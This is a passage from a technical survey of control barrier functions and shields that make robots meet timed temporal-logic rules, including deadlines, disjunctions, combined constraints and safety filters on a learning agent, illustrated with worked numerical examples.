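The method makes even stronger assumptions about the robot, requiring that g(x)g(x)ᵀ be positive definite and that the inputs have no limit. Together, these mean that the robot can change its state in any direction at any speed. The robot with momentum from the wall example does not meet these assumptions even with an infinitely strong motor, because a motor changes the speed directly but the position only indirectly. In exchange for these assumptions, the designer only has to find a candidate barrier, because a robot that meets them can always satisfy the barrier condition wherever the gradient of b is not zero.

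Points where the barrier's gradient is zero need a separate assumption. Between the times when the filter drops a barrier, the safe set must either only grow or only shrink. If it shrinks, the gradient may be zero only in states that will still be safe at the end of the interval. Lindemann and Dimarogonas give an ordinary task that violates this assumption, in which a robot must stay at least 15 metres from (50, 50) and come within 10 metres of (90, 90). Directly behind the obstacle, near (38, 38), the pull toward the target and the push away from the obstacle cancel, so the gradient is zero and the quadratic program may have no solution.

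The method is fast where its assumptions hold. Lindemann and Dimarogonas simulated five wheeled robots, with 15 state variables in total, on a set of tasks lasting 90 seconds. In one task, a robot had to stay in position until another took over. Solving the quadratic program took 5 milliseconds on average on a two-core computer, half the 10 milliseconds available between control steps. The controller minimised control effort, since there was no agent to correct.

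### A limit on speed

Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, put the speed limit into the barrier itself. Their robot sets its own velocity, up to a top speed u_max. For a task with a deadline they use

b(x,t) = r + ρ(x)/u_max,

where r is the time left and ρ is the signed distance to the target region, which is positive inside the region and negative outside. The value of b is the time the robot would have to spare if it drove straight to the target at full speed.

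In the example, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s has the barrier b = 20 − t − D. It may start up to 20 metres from (10, 0), whereas the 2019 barrier allows only 10. If it starts at the origin and α(b) = b, it can drive directly away from the target at full speed for four seconds before the filter intervenes. For a single "eventually" task that the robot has not yet completed, the safe set is the whole winning region, because a robot outside that set cannot arrive in time.

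This barrier also removes some other restrictions. The filter drops the barrier as soon as the robot has visited the target within the window, so a robot that arrives early can leave. The designer can allow a choice between targets by taking a smooth maximum of their barriers. With several tasks, a second barrier reserves enough time to travel to the remaining targets. The method also handles some nested formulas.

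The barrier enforces "always" slightly less exactly. Once the robot has entered the region, Buyukkocak and colleagues hold r at the length of one control step, Δt, until the window closes. The condition b ≥ 0 then allows the robot to be up to u_max·Δt outside the region, which is 10 centimetres at 1 m/s with a 0.1-second step. A designer can compensate by shrinking the region by that amount.

Their guarantee covers only robots that set their velocity directly. When a robot has momentum, its travel time depends on its current velocity as well as its distance from the target. For example, a robot that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and is 3 m from its charger can get there in 1.7 seconds from rest. If it is moving away from the charger at 2 m/s, it needs 3 seconds.

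### Time-varying barriers from static ones

A static barrier for a robot with momentum already contains information about what its motor can do. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2024), in *From Time-Invariant to Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, reuse that information. They start with a static barrier b(x) and add a slack term λ(t) ≥ 0 that depends only on time:

B(x,t) = b(x) + λ(t).

The safe set shrinks as λ falls. The problem is to find how fast λ can fall without requiring more than the motor can deliver.

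The barrier condition answers this if it also holds outside the static safe set. In a state where b is negative, −α(b) is positive, so the condition b' ≥ −α(b) says that some permitted input makes b rise at this rate or faster. The function α thus measures how quickly the system can return from outside. Wiltz and Dimarogonas call b "Λ-shiftable" if the condition holds in all states with b ≥ −Λ. They then let λ take values between 0 and Λ, and require

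λ'(t) ≥ −α_λ(λ(t)), with α_λ(λ) ≤ −α(−λ).

The function α_λ, like α, is strictly increasing and zero at zero, and it must also be either convex or concave. On the edge of the time-varying set, where b = −λ, some permitted input raises b at a rate of at least −α(−λ). Since λ falls no faster than that, this input keeps B from decreasing. The static barrier's condition can be met within the input bound, so the time-varying barrier's condition can be too.

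The first example shows how the method works, and one catch. The 2019 barrier is the sum of a static part and a time-dependent part. The obvious way to split it is 5 − D and 5 − t/3. This split breaks the rule for λ, because the slack reaches zero at full speed when the rule requires it to slow down near zero. But the designer can also aim for a slightly smaller disc and use

b = 4 − D and λ = 6 − t/3.

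The sum is unchanged. At second 15 the slack is still 1, so the rule now allows a constant slope. With a suitable α, the theorem guarantees that a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s can satisfy the barrier.

The 2024 theorem requires b to be differentiable, but 4 − D has a kink at D = 0. In an extended version, *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Wiltz and Dimarogonas allow such kinks. They also allow λ to jump upwards, which enlarges the safe set, so states that were safe before the jump remain safe.

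Their 2024 simulation uses a pendulum with a destabilising force and an input limited to between −20 and 20. They obtain three "always" rules from one static barrier: the angle must never exceed 1.42 radians, must stay within 0.45 radians during one time window, and must stay within 0.225 radians from a later time on. For this barrier, a slack of λ keeps the angle within √λ radians. With the published α_λ, tightening the limit from 0.45 to 0.225 radians takes at least 0.83 seconds. If an operator demanded that change within half a second, this method could not provide a barrier, though another method might.

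The designer still has to find a static barrier that satisfies the barrier condition over a larger set than usual, and many construction methods only check the condition inside the safe set. Lyapunov functions can provide suitable barriers because their condition holds throughout a region around the target. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025), also by Wiltz and Dimarogonas, computes a barrier by solving an optimal control problem over a finite horizon. The result respects the input bound, and the designer can reuse it when the constraints change.

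A slack term also limits how the safe set can change, because it adds the same amount to b in every state. The disc around (10, 0) can grow or shrink, but it can't move. In their 2025 extension, Wiltz and Dimarogonas describe the general treatment of time-varying constraints with barrier functions as an open problem.

### A backup controller with a shrinking horizon

Some filters simulate an emergency manoeuvre instead of using an explicit formula for the safe set. The wall example in the first section was a case worked by hand, with full braking as the manoeuvre. *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to deadlines. Its tasks combine "reach this region within this time window" with "stay out of that region during this time window".

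They give the robot a backup controller that steers it to the target. Let Φ(x,s) be the predicted state after the robot, starting from x, has followed the backup controller for s seconds. For a deadline T, the barrier is

b(x,t) = h(Φ(x, T − t)).

The value of b measures how far inside the target the robot would be at the deadline if the backup controller took over now. At t = T nothing is left to simulate, so b equals h, and a robot still in the safe set is in the target.

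The prediction horizon must shrink as the deadline approaches. Earlier backup filters used a fixed horizon, say two seconds. They guaranteed that the robot could always reach the target within two seconds, but the robot could still put off the visit forever. Under the new barrier, the horizon reaches zero at the deadline.

If the predictions are exact and the backup controller is a fixed control law, the filter always permits at least one action. When the robot follows the backup controller, its predicted end point stays the same, so b stays constant and satisfies the barrier condition. The backup controller respects the input bound, so momentum and weak motors cause no difficulty as long as the robot starts in the safe set. In practice, Zhang and colleagues use a predictive controller that replans at every step. Its predictions can jump slightly between steps, and the researchers bound the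 resulting error.

The filter was tested on a simulated robot that has momentum and moves in a plane. For six seconds, the robot had to stay at least 1.5 metres from an obstacle at (5, 2). It also had to come within one metre of (2, 4) between 0.2 and 3 seconds, and within one metre of (6, 5) between 3.2 and 6 seconds. A human operator's commands, fixed in advance, pushed it steadily towards the upper right. The filter corrected these commands so that the robot reached the targets at 2.77 and 5.76 seconds and avoided the obstacle.

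The prediction covered two seconds, and the filter switched on for each target 0.2 seconds before its window opened. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot can reach the target within two seconds of the filter switching on. For a distant target, the engineer needs a longer prediction or a planner that first brings the robot close enough.

The method also treats "always" more weakly than the 2019 construction, because Zhang and colleagues assume the robot is already in the required region when the window opens. This causes no problem in their test, where the obstacle rule applies from the start. For a rule such as "stay in the loading bay from second 10 to second 20", some other part of the controller would have to bring the robot to the bay by second 10.

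The fragment has no "until" and no disjunction. The filter also needs more computation than the 2019 method because it has to solve a planning problem at every step. To save time, the implemented filter checks the obstacle rule only in the current state. It relies on the backup controller to keep the rest of the predicted path clear.

### Replacing the clock with distance

All these barriers depend on a correct clock. Networked robots sometimes have to correct their clocks, and a correction can instantly move the edge of a shrinking safe set. In a simulation from the preprint *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (Malik, 2026), two robots on crossing paths must stay at least one metre apart. When one clock jumps back by 0.9 seconds, the time-varying barrier suddenly requires more distance than the robots have, and they collide.

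Malik proposes to do without the clock for rules of the form G[0,τ] (h ≥ 0), meaning "stay safe for the next τ seconds". The idea is to start with such a large margin that no sequence of inputs could use it up within τ seconds. The proof assumes that, whatever the inputs, h never falls faster than α(h), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The time needed to use up a margin m is then at least

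I(m) = ∫₀^m ds/α(s).

Malik chooses m so that I(m) = τ, and uses b = h − m as a barrier that depends only on the state.

The preprint's own assumptions make this choice impossible because they also require α to be locally Lipschitz. Near zero, α(s) is therefore at most Ls for some constant L, so 1/α(s) is at least 1/(Ls), whose integral down to zero is infinite. With α(s) = 2s, for example, the integral of 1/α(s) from ε to m is ½ ln(m/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Every positive margin m therefore gives I(m) = ∞, so none corresponds to a horizon of 0.35 seconds or any other finite time.

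Under the assumption that h never falls faster than Lh, h never reaches zero from a positive value, whatever the robots do, so they would need no filter. Real robots do not satisfy this assumption, because two robots one metre apart can still drive towards each other at full speed.

The preprint's example uses a different bound. Each robot has a top speed of 1 m/s, so the gap between them can close at up to 2 m/s. This constant bound does not vanish at zero, so it falls outside the theorem's assumptions, but it makes the integral finite. For τ = 0.35 seconds, the margin is 0.7 metres and the barrier requires a distance of 1.7 metres. The calculation is sound, since robots that start 1.7 metres apart cannot come closer than one metre within 0.35 seconds. The theorem could be repaired by allowing constant bounds of this kind.

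Even then, the filter would enforce a much stronger rule than the original. The STL formula requires a distance of one metre for 0.35 seconds and nothing afterwards, whereas the barrier requires 1.7 metres permanently, as Malik notes for a filter that runs continuously. The margin also grows with the duration of the rule, so a 30-second rule would require the robots to stay 61 metres apart. Because these robots can stop instantly, a static barrier at one metre, which also needs no clock, would keep them safe for any length of time.

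The extra distance is a buffer against late information. In 30 simulated runs with random network delays, the robots with Malik's barrier came within about 1.5 metres of each other on average, using part of the buffer but keeping the required one metre. With a time-varying barrier, the average minimum distance was 0.78 metres. An engineer could size such a buffer from the expected delay and the robots' top speeds, without considering the duration of the STL rule.

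A barrier that depends only on the robot's position can keep the robot near its charger, but this approach does not carry over to "eventually". At any given position, the barrier imposes the same constraint whether the robot has just set out or has waited for an hour. To make the robot arrive by a deadline, the filter has to keep track of time.

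## Combining several barriers in one filter

Most robots must follow several rules at once. A delivery robot may have to stay out of a loading bay, reach a shelf by one deadline and get back to its charger by another. The filter then needs a single action that satisfies every rule, and such an action may not exist even if each barrier is valid alone.

### One inequality for each rule

The simplest approach is to stack the barrier conditions. The quadratic program gets one linear inequality for each of the p barriers:

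b_i'(x,t,u) ≥ −α_i(b_i(x,t)) for i = 1, …, p.

As long as the program has a solution, every b_i stays non-negative, and so does their pointwise minimum. But a valid barrier only guarantees a solution to its own inequality, so the combined program may not have one.

Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, give an exact test for when all the inequalities have a common solution. Write each one as a_i·u + c_i ≥ 0, where a_i describes how the input affects b_i and c_i collects the terms that do not contain the input. If inputs are unlimited, a common solution exists if and only if

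Σ λ_i c_i ≥ 0 for all weights λ_i ≥ 0 with Σ λ_i a_i = 0.

In one direction, if the weights make the input cancel out, no command can change the weighted sum, so it must already be non-negative. The converse follows from duality theory for linear inequalities. Molnar and Ames prove the result for static barriers, but the algebra is the same for time-varying ones, with ∂b_i/∂t included in c_i.

### The smooth minimum

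An engineer can also merge the barriers into one function. The pointwise minimum has kinks where two barriers are equal, and at a kink it has no gradient for the barrier condition to use. Lindemann and Dimarogonas therefore replace it with a smooth minimum:

b = −ln(e^(−b₁) + … + e^(−b_p)).

Let m be the smallest of the b_i. The sum contains e^(−m) and its other terms are positive, so the sum is at least e^(−m) and b is at most m. Keeping b non-negative therefore keeps every b_i non-negative, so the combined filter is sound. No term is larger than e^(−m), so the sum is at most p·e^(−m) and b is at least m − ln p. The smooth minimum is therefore conservative by at most ln p, which is 0.69 for two barriers and 2.3 for ten.

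How much 0.69 matters depends on the units. For example, if a robot drives along a corridor two metres wide and y is its distance in metres from the centre line, positive on one side and negative on the other, the barriers for the two walls are 1 + y and 1 − y. With the smooth minimum, the robot may move 0.82 metres from the centre line instead of 1 metre. In a corridor one metre wide, the smooth minimum is negative even on the centre line (0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19), so the filter has no safe state.

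A sharpness parameter η > 0 fixes this. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, Lindemann and Dimarogonas use

b = −(1/η) ln(e^(−ηb₁) + … + e^(−ηb_p)),

which is sound for every η and too low by at most (ln p)/η. With η = 10, the robot can use the one-metre corridor to within a hundredth of a millimetre of the walls. Making η very large has a price, since the exponentials can cause numerical problems, as Molnar and Ames warn.

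### Dropping a barrier after its deadline

A filter that combines tasks with different deadlines also has to remove some of their barriers from the sum as it runs. Lindemann and Dimarogonas describe a robot that must come within 10 metres of the origin at some moment between seconds 5 and 15, and stay within 10 metres of (100, 100) from second 55 to second 60. The targets are 141 metres apart. If the barrier for the first task stayed in the sum, the robot would still have to be near the origin at second 55, and the combined safe set would be empty.

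The filter therefore drops each barrier at the end of its time window. Dropping a barrier removes a term from the sum, which makes the sum smaller and b larger, so every state that was safe remains safe. The designer knows the time of each drop in advance and can check the intervals between drops separately.

In this example, the robot has 40 seconds between the two windows. When the deadlines are closer together, two barriers can conflict before the filter can drop either.

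### Two deadlines in opposite directions

A robot on a straight track starts at x = 0 and sets its own velocity, up to 1 m/s either way (x' = u, |u| ≤ 1). It has to reach x ≥ 4 by second 5 and x ≤ −4 by second 12. For each task, the designer uses the time the robot would have to spare if it drove straight to the target at full speed:

b₁ = 1 − t + x and b₂ = 8 − t − x.

Each barrier is valid alone because some input always meets its condition. Driving right at full speed keeps b₁ constant, and driving left at full speed keeps b₂ constant.

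The two tasks are also compatible, but with no time to spare. If the robot drives right at full speed, it reaches x = 4 at second 4. It then needs eight seconds to reach x = −4, so it arrives exactly at second 12.

Now suppose the robot is still at x = 0 after one second. Then b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 7, so the state lies in both safe sets, but the robot can no longer complete both tasks. If it goes right first, it reaches x = 4 at second 5 at the earliest and x = −4 at second 13, after the second deadline. If it goes left first, it misses the first deadline. b₂ accounts only for the time of a direct trip to the left, not for the detour that the other task requires.

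The conflict becomes visible in the barriers only later. At time t, the first safe set contains the positions x ≥ t − 1, and the second contains x ≤ 8 − t. Their overlap shrinks until, at 4.5 seconds, it contains only x = 3.5. After that it is empty, and the filter would not drop b₁ for another half second.

The quadratic program fails even earlier. With α(b) = γb, the two conditions are

u ≥ 1 − γb₁ and u ≤ γb₂ − 1.

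Both barrier constraints can hold only if γ(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 2. Since b₁ + b₂ = 9 − 2t wherever the robot is, the program with γ = 1 has no solution after 3.5 seconds. The test by Molnar and Ames gives the same inequality when the two barriers have equal weights. The inequality does not include the speed limit, so a faster motor would not help unless the designer also changed the barriers.

At the start, the filter with γ = 1 also accepts any speed from 0 to 1 m/s to the right, although anything below full speed makes the second deadline impossible to meet. Even if the agent drives at full speed, the filter begins to slow the robot after three seconds because b₂ is falling at twice its usual rate, and the robot misses the only schedule that works. Merging the barriers into a smooth minimum with η = 1 is slightly worse, because the combined safe set is then empty from about 3.8 seconds onward.

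With a second deadline of 14 seconds instead of 12, the safe sets still overlap when the filter drops b₁, and the robot can complete both tasks from every state in the overlap. But b₁ + b₂ is now 11 − 2t, so the program has no solution after 4.5 seconds if γ = 1, though it has one throughout if γ = 2. A designer therefore has to check both that the robot can complete the tasks from every state in the combined safe set and that the chosen functions α let the filter make it do so. For the original deadlines, the designer needs a barrier that accounts for the second journey from the beginning.

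### Establishing joint feasibility in advance

The robot on the track can change its position directly. Momentum adds another kind of conflict. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) illustrates it with a robot heading into a corner. The robot's motors can accelerate it by up to 1 m/s² along the line into the corner and, independently, by up to 1 m/s² sideways.

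Suppose the walls meet at a right angle, and the robot is a quarter of a metre from the corner and moving towards it at 1 m/s. It could avoid the left wall by braking and swerving right as hard as possible, and the right wall by braking and swerving left. So the state lies on the edge of both safe sets, and each barrier condition has a solution on its own. But the robot cannot swerve both ways, and braking straight takes half a metre, so it will hit one of the walls.

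Each barrier was wrongly designed as if the whole input range were available to it. Breeden and Panagou instead design each barrier for a smaller set of inputs U', chosen so that manoeuvres from U' can be combined without exceeding the real input bound U. In the corner example, the two accelerations in U' may add up to at most 0.83 m/s². The new barriers require the robot to be 0.60 metres from the corner at 1 m/s, slightly more than the half metre it needs. If the input bound instead limits total acceleration, designing each barrier for 71% of the limit is enough in two dimensions, and 58% is enough in three.

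With this reserve, a common input exists for any number of barriers, provided no two interfere. Two barriers interfere if the input directions that raise them are more than 90 degrees apart. Walls that meet at an angle of 90 degrees or more do not interfere. The barriers in the two-deadline example do, because an input to the right raises one and an input to the left raises the other. These directions are 180 degrees apart, the largest possible angle.

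Breeden and Panagou propose an algorithm that adds barriers when existing ones interfere. It looks for states on the edge of at least two safe sets where no permitted input satisfies all of their barrier conditions, groups these states into clusters, constructs a barrier that excludes one cluster, and repeats the search. In a corner narrower than 90 degrees, one extra barrier that limits the speed towards the corner is enough. A harder test involved a rotating body with a sensitive instrument that must not point in either of two directions. The algorithm found two clusters and added a barrier for each.

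The search only has to cover the edges because the program can adjust α. It can multiply each α_i by a factor of at least 1, subject to a penalty, which would resolve the 14-second example with γ = 1. This does not help on the edge of a safe set, since α(0) = 0 whatever the factor. If the algorithm finishes, the program always has a solution. But the algorithm may not finish, and the resulting safe set is usually smaller than the largest possible one. The method also applies only to static limits on position and velocity, so a designer could not use it for deadlines without extending the theory.

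*Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees* (2023) handles the input bound differently, by making the command part of the state. An auxiliary system generates the robot's command, and the filter controls that system. The input bound becomes a safety constraint on the enlarged state, and the designer can combine it with the other constraints.

### Rules with "or"

So far, every rule had to hold. In many tasks, though, the robot only has to satisfy at least one of several rules. For example, it avoids a rectangular obstacle if it stays to the left of it, to the right of it, above it or below it. The combined function is then the pointwise maximum of the b_i, which is non-negative when at least one b_i is.

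Molnar and Ames smooth the maximum in much the same way as the minimum:

b = (1/κ) ln(e^(κb₁) + … + e^(κb_p)),

where κ plays the role of η. This function errs on the dangerous side, because it exceeds the true maximum by up to (ln p)/κ. To make it safe, the designer subtracts that amount as a buffer. For the rectangle, the full buffer is (ln 4)/κ. Molnar and Ames subtract only (ln 2)/κ in their simulations, because just two of the four barriers meet at any corner. The resulting safe set follows the corners closely, but their general proof covers only the larger buffer.

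The two operations can also be nested. In one simulation, an agent passes three rectangular obstacles. The barriers for the four sides of each obstacle are joined by "or", and the obstacles are joined by "and". All twelve barriers go into a single function, so the filter has one inequality and an explicit solution. This construction does not guarantee that the combined function is a valid barrier.

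Deadlines make smoothing much riskier. Suppose the robot on the track has chargers at x = −6 and x = 6, and must come within a metre of either one within ten seconds. A suitable barrier is

b = max(1 − |x + 6|, 1 − |x − 6|) + 5 − t/2.

The robot starts at x = 0, midway between the chargers and on the edge of the safe set. It could drive towards either charger at half a metre per second and arrive in time. But the gradient of the smooth maximum is zero there, because any step towards one charger is an equal step away from the other. The barrier b falls by 0.5 per second whatever the robot does, so the program has no solution. With a static obstacle, this robot's program would still have a solution at a point of zero gradient, because b would not be falling.

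Keeping the exact maximum is not enough alone. Methods for functions with kinks often require every barrier that attains the maximum to satisfy the condition. At x = 0, this would require both chargers' barriers to rise at once, which is impossible. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions*, avoid this by solving a separate optimisation problem for each barrier that attains the maximum. Each problem requires its barrier to rise fast enough and the robot to move into the region where that barrier is the largest. The controller then applies the solution that takes the least control effort. In the charger example, the solutions u = 0.5 and u = −0.5 take equal effort, so the controller can apply either.

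Wiltz and Dimarogonas also adapt the rule for dropping barriers to choices between whole timed tasks. The controller drops the entire "or" as soon as the robot completes one of the tasks. It permanently rules out a task once that task's barrier becomes negative, because a robot that has left a region where it was supposed to remain cannot make up for that by going back.

The controller was tested in a one-minute simulation with three robots. In one task, at least one pair of robots had to come within a distance of 10 of each other between seconds 10 and 20. The controller ran every 20 milliseconds and needed 16 milliseconds per step on average. The guarantee assumes that the robots can apply sufficiently large inputs. It also requires concave predicate functions, which allow "within 10 metres of this point" but not "at least 10 metres from it". A separate mechanism kept the robots from colliding.

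### When one of the alternatives disappears

A choice can also trap the robot. The section on deadlines mentioned a safe set made of two rooms, one of which shrinks to nothing. With "or", a designer can easily create such a set by accident. Suppose the robot has to stay in one of two bays on the track, each two metres wide and centred on x = −5 and x = 5, and the left bay gradually closes over ten seconds:

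b = max(1 − t/10 − |x + 5|, 1 − |x − 5|).

The robot is parked in the middle of the left bay. With γ = 1, the filter lets it stay there for nine seconds, and then the program has no solution. By then the nearest point of the right bay is nine metres away. The filter would also have stopped the robot from leaving earlier, because the track between the bays is outside the safe set.

Wiltz and Dimarogonas exclude such cases by assuming that, until the tasks are finished, every local maximum of b over the states stays above some positive constant. The left bay violates this assumption because its peak sinks to zero. The two-deadline example also violates it, because the largest value of min(b₁, b₂) reaches zero at second 4.5. Wiltz and Dimarogonas say the assumption excludes formulas that require predictions. The designer has to check beforehand whether a given task requires predictions.

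### At least r of p rules

Some rules lie between "and" and "or". For instance, a team of robots may have to keep at least two of its members at a site, no matter which. Writing out every acceptable combination quickly becomes impractical, since "at least five of ten" already has 638 of them. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, need only one inequality per barrier. They sort the barrier values, take the r-th largest as a pivot h, and require

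b_k' ≥ −α(h + |b_k − h|) for every k.

The barrier at the pivot must satisfy the usual condition. The further a barrier's value is from the pivot, the faster that value may fall.

Suppose three robots guard a site, at least two must stay within 10 metres of it, and α(b) = b. Robots A, B and C are 6, 9 and 13 metres away, so their barrier values are 4, 1 and −3, and the pivot is 1. A may move away at up to 4 m/s, B at up to 1 m/s and C at up to 5 m/s. If C comes back to 8 metres, the values are 4, 1 and 2, and the pivot rises to 2. C has then taken B's place without the designer having to specify which robot relieves which, and B may move away at up to 3 m/s.

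The method enforces the exact rule without a smoothing error and extends to nested combinations, but it does not guarantee that the inequalities have a common solution. Ong and colleagues note that this is less of a problem for teams, because each robot has its own motors and can satisfy its own inequality. For a single robot, they leave a full account of feasibility to future work. The method is also designed for static rules. At the midpoint between the two chargers, it would require both barriers to rise.

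### The same conflicts in a shield

To enforce several rules with one shield, the designer builds an automaton for each rule and takes their product, whose states record the progress on every rule. The algorithm from the warm-water tank example then computes the winning region for all the rules together.

In a simple model of the two-deadline example, the robot can move one metre left or right, or stay where it is, each second. The model needs nine positions from −4 to 4, thirteen times from 0 to 12, and four combinations of completed and uncompleted tasks, which makes 468 states plus a trap state. While neither task is complete, the winning states are those with x ≥ t. The state x = 0 at second 1 is therefore losing, so at the start the shield permits only full speed to the right. If the second deadline were 11 seconds, the starting state would be losing, and the designer would know this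 before the robot moved.

Rules with "or" are no harder to handle, because the algorithm compares possible next states and does not need a gradient. At the midpoint between two chargers, it finds that moving toward either one is a winning choice. It marks the closing bay as losing from the first second, since the robot cannot reach the other bay without breaking the rule.

The shield's drawback is the number of states it has to track. Each additional task of the form "reach this place by this time" doubles that number, so ten such tasks multiply the grid by 1,024. A barrier filter adds only one term to a sum or one row to a quadratic program for each task. The position grid is also much larger for a robot with momentum, and its cells reintroduce the rounding errors from the cart example. If several rules use separate clocks that start at different times, the product must also include every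 clock.

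## Nested deadlines and ordered visits

The barriers in the last two sections give every task a deadline that the designer knows in advance. Nested formulas create deadlines that depend on what the robot has already done. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use such a formula to keep a simulated robot charged while it learns:

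G[0,210] F[0,90] charger.

With time in seconds, this means that at every moment from 0 to 210, the robot must be at the charger or reach it within 90 seconds. It has to make its first visit by second 90 and each later one within 90 seconds of leaving the charger, until it has been there at or after second 210. If the visits are short, it needs at least three.

A safe set that shrinks onto the charger by second 90 guarantees the first visit. The set must then expand again, and when it must shrink back depends on when the robot last charged. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s is 40 metres from the charger at second 60. If it last charged at second 10, its next visit is due at second 100 and it can just arrive in time. If it has not charged yet, the visit is due at second 90 and it will be late. Both cases have the same position and time, so no barrier b(x,t) can accept the first and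 reject the second.

A designer could avoid the problem by fixing the visits at seconds 90, 180 and 270. The safe set would then shrink, jump outwards and shrink again, which the 2025 extension by Wiltz and Dimarogonas allows. But a robot that charged at second 80 would have to be back at the charger ten seconds later. A shield's automaton would instead include a counter for the time since the last visit. Researchers have extended barrier filters in several ways to get a similar effect.

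### Sequential barriers

A sequential barrier measures whether a robot can still make a list of visits in order and by their deadlines. *Advancing Optimization-Based Planning and Control of Mobile Robots under Temporal Logic* (Büyükkoçak, 2024) develops this method from the 2022 barrier that measures how much time a robot has to spare.

The designer supplies the target regions, their time windows and the robot's top speed u_max. An algorithm searches for an order of visits that the robot can complete. For targets that stand still, the barrier for the i-th visit in that order is

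b_i(x,t) = τ_i(t) − [dist(x,P₁) + dist(P₁,P₂) + … + dist(P_{i−1},P_i)] / u_max.

P₁ to P_i are the next i targets on the route, and τ_i is the time left for the i-th visit. If a later visit has an earlier deadline, τ_i uses that deadline. The distance between two targets is measured from the point of the first that is farthest from the second, because the robot might leave from there. The filter enforces the smallest of the b_i. When the robot reaches P₁, the filter removes P₁ from the list.

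This repairs the two-deadline example from the previous section, in which a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s starts at x = 0 and has to reach x ≥ 4 by second 5 and x ≤ −4 by second 12. The robot enters the right-hand region at x = 4, so the designer can treat that point as the first target. The second leg is then 8 metres long, and the barriers are

b₁ = (5 − t) − (4 − x) = 1 + x − t,
b₂ = (12 − t) − (4 − x) − 8 = x − t.

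Since b₂ is always the smaller of the two, the filter enforces x − t ≥ 0. The new barrier is −1 for a robot still at x = 0 after one second, so it excludes this state, which the separate barriers wrongly accepted. The barrier is zero at the start, so the filter permits only full speed to the right. At x = 4, the filter drops the first visit. The remaining barrier, (12 − t) − (x + 4), is also zero at that point, so the robot has to turn round immediately and drive left at full speed. Before the robot moves, the algorithm rejects the reverse order because it would miss the first deadline.

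Sequential barriers also prevent the inequalities from conflicting. Each b_i depends on the robot's position only through the distance to the first target, so an input that raises one raises them all. With a second deadline of 14 seconds, the filter enforces 1 + x − t ≥ 0 until the first visit, and the quadratic program has a solution for every γ > 0. With the separate barriers, it eventually had no solution when γ = 1.

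The algorithm splits a periodic rule, such as the charging rule, into individual visits. The filter then has to update the deadlines as the robot completes each visit. For example, a robot that charges briefly at second 50 is due back at second 140, even if the original plan had the second visit at second 180.

Büyükkoçak's fragment of STL allows "or" and lets one temporal operator contain another. It excludes formulas such as F[0,60](h₁ ≥ 0 ∧ G[0,10](h₂ ≥ 0)), which join an elementary statement and a temporal operator inside "eventually". The method requires a robot that can set its own velocity in any direction, and it assumes that there are no obstacles. If a wall turns a 10-metre trip to the charger into a 30-metre detour, a robot moving at 1 m/s has 20 seconds less to spare than the barrier indicates.

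### Recharging during training

Yüksel and colleagues use sequential barriers to filter a reinforcement-learning agent. Their robot follows x' = u + d, where d is an unknown disturbance of at most d_max. The targets move along unknown paths, but the filter uses their current positions, velocities and top speeds. It accounts for the worst case, in which the disturbance always pushes the robot back and the target always moves away.

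For example, suppose the charger is 20 metres away and can move at up to 0.5 m/s, and 30 seconds remain. By the deadline, the charger could be 15 metres farther away, or 35 metres in total. If the robot's top speed is 2 m/s and the disturbance can slow it by 0.5 m/s, the robot needs 35/1.5 ≈ 23 seconds to cover that distance. The barrier's value is therefore about 30 − 23 = 7 seconds.

The agent receives rewards for reaching and monitoring a goal region, but none for obeying the STL rule. At each step, it requests a velocity, the quadratic program computes the smallest correction, and the agent learns from the corrected action. Each training episode lasts 300 steps and starts in a state from which some order of visits is feasible.

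In the first test, two chargers drove back and forth along roads, and the robot had to visit either one in every window of 90 steps. When the robot could visit either charger next, the filter selected the one with the higher barrier value. The robot satisfied the rule in 99.56% of cases over the whole of training. The second test had two randomly moving targets and a charger that moved in a circle. The robot had to begin a ten-step stay at one target within the first 60 steps, begin another at the second target between steps 150 and 180, and visit the charger in every window of 110 steps. The satisfaction rate was 95.2%. Yüksel and colleagues attribute the lower rate to stricter deadlines and to targets that sometimes moved far apart. In both tests, the agent earned less reward than an agent without the STL rule because it had to leave the goal region for its visits.

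The rates fall short of 100% because the program can relax the barrier condition. It enforces

b' ≥ −γb − ε,

where the slack ε ≥ 0 carries a heavy penalty. If b starts non-negative, it then never falls below −ε/γ. Since b measures time, the robot can be late by at most ε/γ. With γ = 0.5 per step and ε = 1, that is two steps. The researchers say that the violations were mainly late arrivals of this kind.

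The slack turns a hard constraint into a bounded delay, but an engineer learns the bound only after the run, from the largest slack that occurred. The program computes a new ε at every step, and the theorem does not limit how large it can become. In continuous time, a robot that only has to make visits would not need the slack, because driving at full speed towards the first target keeps b from falling even in the worst case. But a controller that acts in steps may let b fall below zero, and the condition then requires b to rise, which the motors may be unable to achieve.

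Yüksel and colleagues describe their framework as model-free. This is true of the agent, but the filter relies on a given model, x' = u + d with a known limit on d. For robots that must turn or accelerate, they suggest conservative estimates of the time needed to rotate and drive, and leave the reachability analysis to others.

### A tree of reachable sets

*Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications* (Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas, 2023) allows more general dynamics, x' = f(x,u) with an input bound, and deeper nesting. It translates the formula into a tree of sets, working from the innermost statement outwards. An "eventually" over the window [a,b] turns a set S into the set of states from which some input brings the system into S at some time in the window. An "always" turns S into the set of states from which some input keeps the system in S throughout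 the window.

Consider a robot on a track with a top speed of 1 m/s, a charger that covers |x| ≤ 1, and the formula

F[0,15] G[2,10] (|x| ≤ 1).

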